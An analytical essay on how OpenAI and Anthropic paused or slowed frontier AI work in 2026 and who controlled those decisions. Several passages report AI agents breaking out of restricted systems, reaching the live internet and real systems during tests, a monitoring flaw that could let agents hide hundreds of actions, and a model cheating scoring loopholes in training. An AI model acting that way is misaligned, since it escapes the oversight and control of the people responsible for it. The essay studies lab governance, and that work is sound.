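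During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its own restricted systems. They found several ways to do it, and the company fixed the flaws before it resumed training. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, including one that agents could have exploited to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told them it had repaired every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

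OpenAI had made the monitoring a condition of further training. Altman can impose that condition, but he can't tell whether his staff and their agents are meeting it unless the monitors work.

### Anthropic's slower spring

Anthropic had made larger changes in the spring, before any known break-in by one of its models. In early April its security team took charge of a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards, and the product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet fixed criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

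Anthropic also froze its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. An environment is a set of tasks and a way to score a model's attempts at them. If the scoring has a loophole, the model can learn to cheat. In February Anthropic had discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after seeing signs of such cheating. By spring it was producing environments faster than its staff could check them. During the freeze it removed more than 10% of the environments in use from training until someone had fixed them.

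Amodei presumably approved all this, but Anthropic credits the security team with starting the work on defences. The Superalignment team at OpenAI had a very different experience. One likely explanation is that better security protected something all of Anthropic valued. Mythos was good enough for well-resourced attackers to want to steal it, and a theft would have harmed product teams as much as anyone. Faulty environments also make worse models. Anthropic slowed down partly so it could stay in the race, which gave its staff less reason to resist than if it were dropping out.

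Even so, the order lost some of its effect as it passed down through the company. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automated monitors' warnings about an environment as false alarms, and flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. The effort also missed tests run by outside organisations, where Anthropic's models got onto the internet and into real systems.

### Keeping Mythos from the public

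Anthropic decided in April not to put Mythos on general release. If the delay reduced the company's lead as much as Amodei thinks, it set the company back more than any other slowdown that a lab has described. By August, selected partners could use a later version, Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity safeguards that limit what ordinary customers can do with models such as Claude Fable 5.

A leader has firmer control over releasing a model than over most things a lab does. Customers cannot use a model until the company offers it, so employees don't have to interpret the order or change how they work. The danger to the decision comes from rivals, who can release something similar.

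But a lab that withholds its best model from customers gives up sales without slowing its research much, because it can still use the model itself. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally, for example to look for weaknesses in its test environments. Such a delay should reassure people who fear what customers might do with a model, but not people who fear that AI will soon design its own successors, because that work happens inside the lab.

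### Promises to pause

Anthropic dropped its best-known promise to stop in February 2026, the same month that, by Amodei's account, it began holding back Mythos. Under earlier versions of its responsible scaling policy, which sets out the safeguards it will have in place as its models become more capable, the company had promised to pause training if it did not yet have the safeguards a model required. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the reason for the change was that a promise by one company to halt training made no sense if its competitors pressed on, according to Coinlive, a news site relaying an interview in TIME.

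OpenAI had weakened its rules for a similar reason. In April 2025 it wrote into its Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its requirements if another lab released a high-risk system without comparable protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). In August 2026, days after Astra reached the framework's highest threshold, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. It presented the revision as a way to add safeguards, and those it had already introduced were stricter than before, but the people revising the framework were the ones it was supposed to restrain.

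Kaplan's argument is reasonable if a pause is meant to reduce the danger from the whole industry, but much weaker if it is meant to stop the lab's own model from doing harm. Anthropic's pause in August fits this distinction, because the company stopped training it considered unsafe without waiting for anyone else.

A written promise can also help the leader who makes it. A chief executive who halts a model under a published rule can tell impatient investors that she had no choice. Without the rule, she has to defend each pause as her own judgement. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* cites a report that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings about AI, though another investor found the warnings credible. If investors like the first group objected to a pause, Amodei would be in a weaker position than before February.

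### Refusing the Pentagon

Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Unlike an ordinary customer, the government could punish the company for refusing. The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems.

Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI then signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", as TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports. They urged their own companies to resist the same pressure. They wrote that officials were trying to make each company fear that the others would give in, and "that strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand". The employees were trying to solve an assurance game by supplying that information.

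It could do that only for the staff. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, so their leaders may have seen the refusal as an opportunity, while their employees saw a common cause. If the terms were the same, Anthropic's refusal settled only what Anthropic would do, and the Pentagon could still buy from another company.

Google's history suggests that a refusal staff impose on their leaders may not last. In 2018 thousands of its workers protested against Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used machine learning to analyse drone footage. Google let its contract expire and published principles that ruled out building technology designed to cause harm, or surveillance that violated international norms. Less than eight years later, it was reportedly discussing the business Anthropic had turned down.

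Anthropic only had to withhold its agreement to refuse. Judging by its listing in November, the penalty did not frighten investors much, or not for long. But the refusal covered only two uses of Anthropic's models, and the company could keep building and selling them. An investor could regard the lost contracts as a small part of future sales, but could not take that view if Amodei stopped developing new models.

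### A request to pause

The New York Times reported in early December 2026 that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret. The agency wanted them to leave any further work to a small team coordinating with it. The labs had earlier told the government about weaknesses they had found.

Anthropic and OpenAI responded with a joint statement on 5 December but did not announce a pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

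For months the labs' leaders had said that they could not slow down alone and needed the government to involve everyone. In this case an agency approached both leading labs together about one narrow field, and they preferred to set their own conditions. They may have been right, because a pause by two American companies would not stop researchers elsewhere from finding the same weaknesses, and people who defend computer systems need to know about them. The agency may also have cared more about secrecy than safety. Still, neither lab announced a stop in response to the shared request, which suggests that they have reasons to continue their research besides rivalry with each other.

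### Rules, incidents and personal decisions

The table compares these decisions. It leaves out Anthropic's delay of its next training run from November to January, which had not ended by early December.

| Decision in 2026 | What prompted it | What stopped | How long it lasted | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses military terms | Its own limits on two uses | Use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons | No fixed term | The Pentagon penalised it, and rivals reportedly negotiated to take its place |
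| Anthropic withholds Mythos | The model's abilities | General release, though not use inside the company | February to June, by Amodei's account | Partners gained access to a later version |
| Anthropic's spring overhaul | Problems its own staff had noticed | Changes to training environments, and most new product features | About a month for the environments | Work resumed after repairs |
| OpenAI's first pause | The July break-in, then the finding on Astra | Some reinforcement learning, including the largest planned run | Two weeks for some models, until 28 August for the largest run | Astra went on sale on 3 September |
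| Anthropic's summer pause | Its models' entry into real systems during tests | Riskier reinforcement learning and some cybersecurity tests | Several weeks | Most of the training had resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI's second pause | An agent reaching the live internet | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Up to 11 days | Training resumed, except for the model involved |
| Cryptography request | A government agency's concern | No research, as far as the labs have announced | Not applicable | The labs restricted access to the findings |

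It is hard to tell whether OpenAI's written rule, the alarming incident or its chief executive's stated wish to slow down mattered most, but the order of events rules out some explanations. By 30 July Altman was saying that the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training, and that it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios. That was a week before the company judged Astra possibly critical, so the Preparedness Framework cannot have caused the first pause. Some people in the industry credited the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July, but it cannot have caused OpenAI to restrict its research computers, because the company did that straight after the break-in, before the letter.

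The framework probably led to the restrictions on Astra. The model had played no part in the break-in, and Forlini notes that OpenAI had committed to pausing development at the critical level. The wording of the rule also mattered. OpenAI's staff acted as soon as they could not rule out that Astra was critical, without waiting for proof.

Anthropic's experience suggests that an incident alone can be enough to make a lab slow down. The company had dropped its promise to pause, and its published report did not require one, but it stopped some of its training after its models entered real systems. Nobody has yet seen a rule make a lab slow down without an incident. When OpenAI applied its framework to Astra, its staff were already alarmed and the public was watching. A rule would face a much harder test if a model crossed its threshold when nothing had gone wrong and a rival was about to release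 something better.

Personal judgement probably mattered most in the refusal of military terms and the withholding of Mythos, since no accident forced either decision. But the companies use "we" when explaining their decisions, and no chief executive is on record as overruling colleagues who wanted to carry on. A different leader of Anthropic might have accepted the Pentagon's terms, or the co-founders and staff might have insisted on refusing them whoever was in charge, in which case Amodei did not control the outcome.

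*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". His objection is fair, because each lab chose when to stop and what was safe enough to restart, and outsiders learned most of the details afterwards. The labs' leaders seem able to control these decisions. They can postpone a run for some weeks, make it conditional on new safeguards, or keep a finished model from customers, and in 2026 neither their staff nor their investors forced them to reverse such a decision.

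No one knows whether they could also change a lab's direction, because none of them tried. OpenAI said from the start of the Astra delay that it would eventually release the model. Anthropic's engineers knew what they had to achieve before they could go back to building products. People will put up with a lot when they know it will end, but a leader who announced a halt with no conditions for restarting would be asking them to accept one that might never end. OpenAI is known to have abandoned training altogether for only one model, the one involved in September's incident, and it was training its other models again within two weeks.
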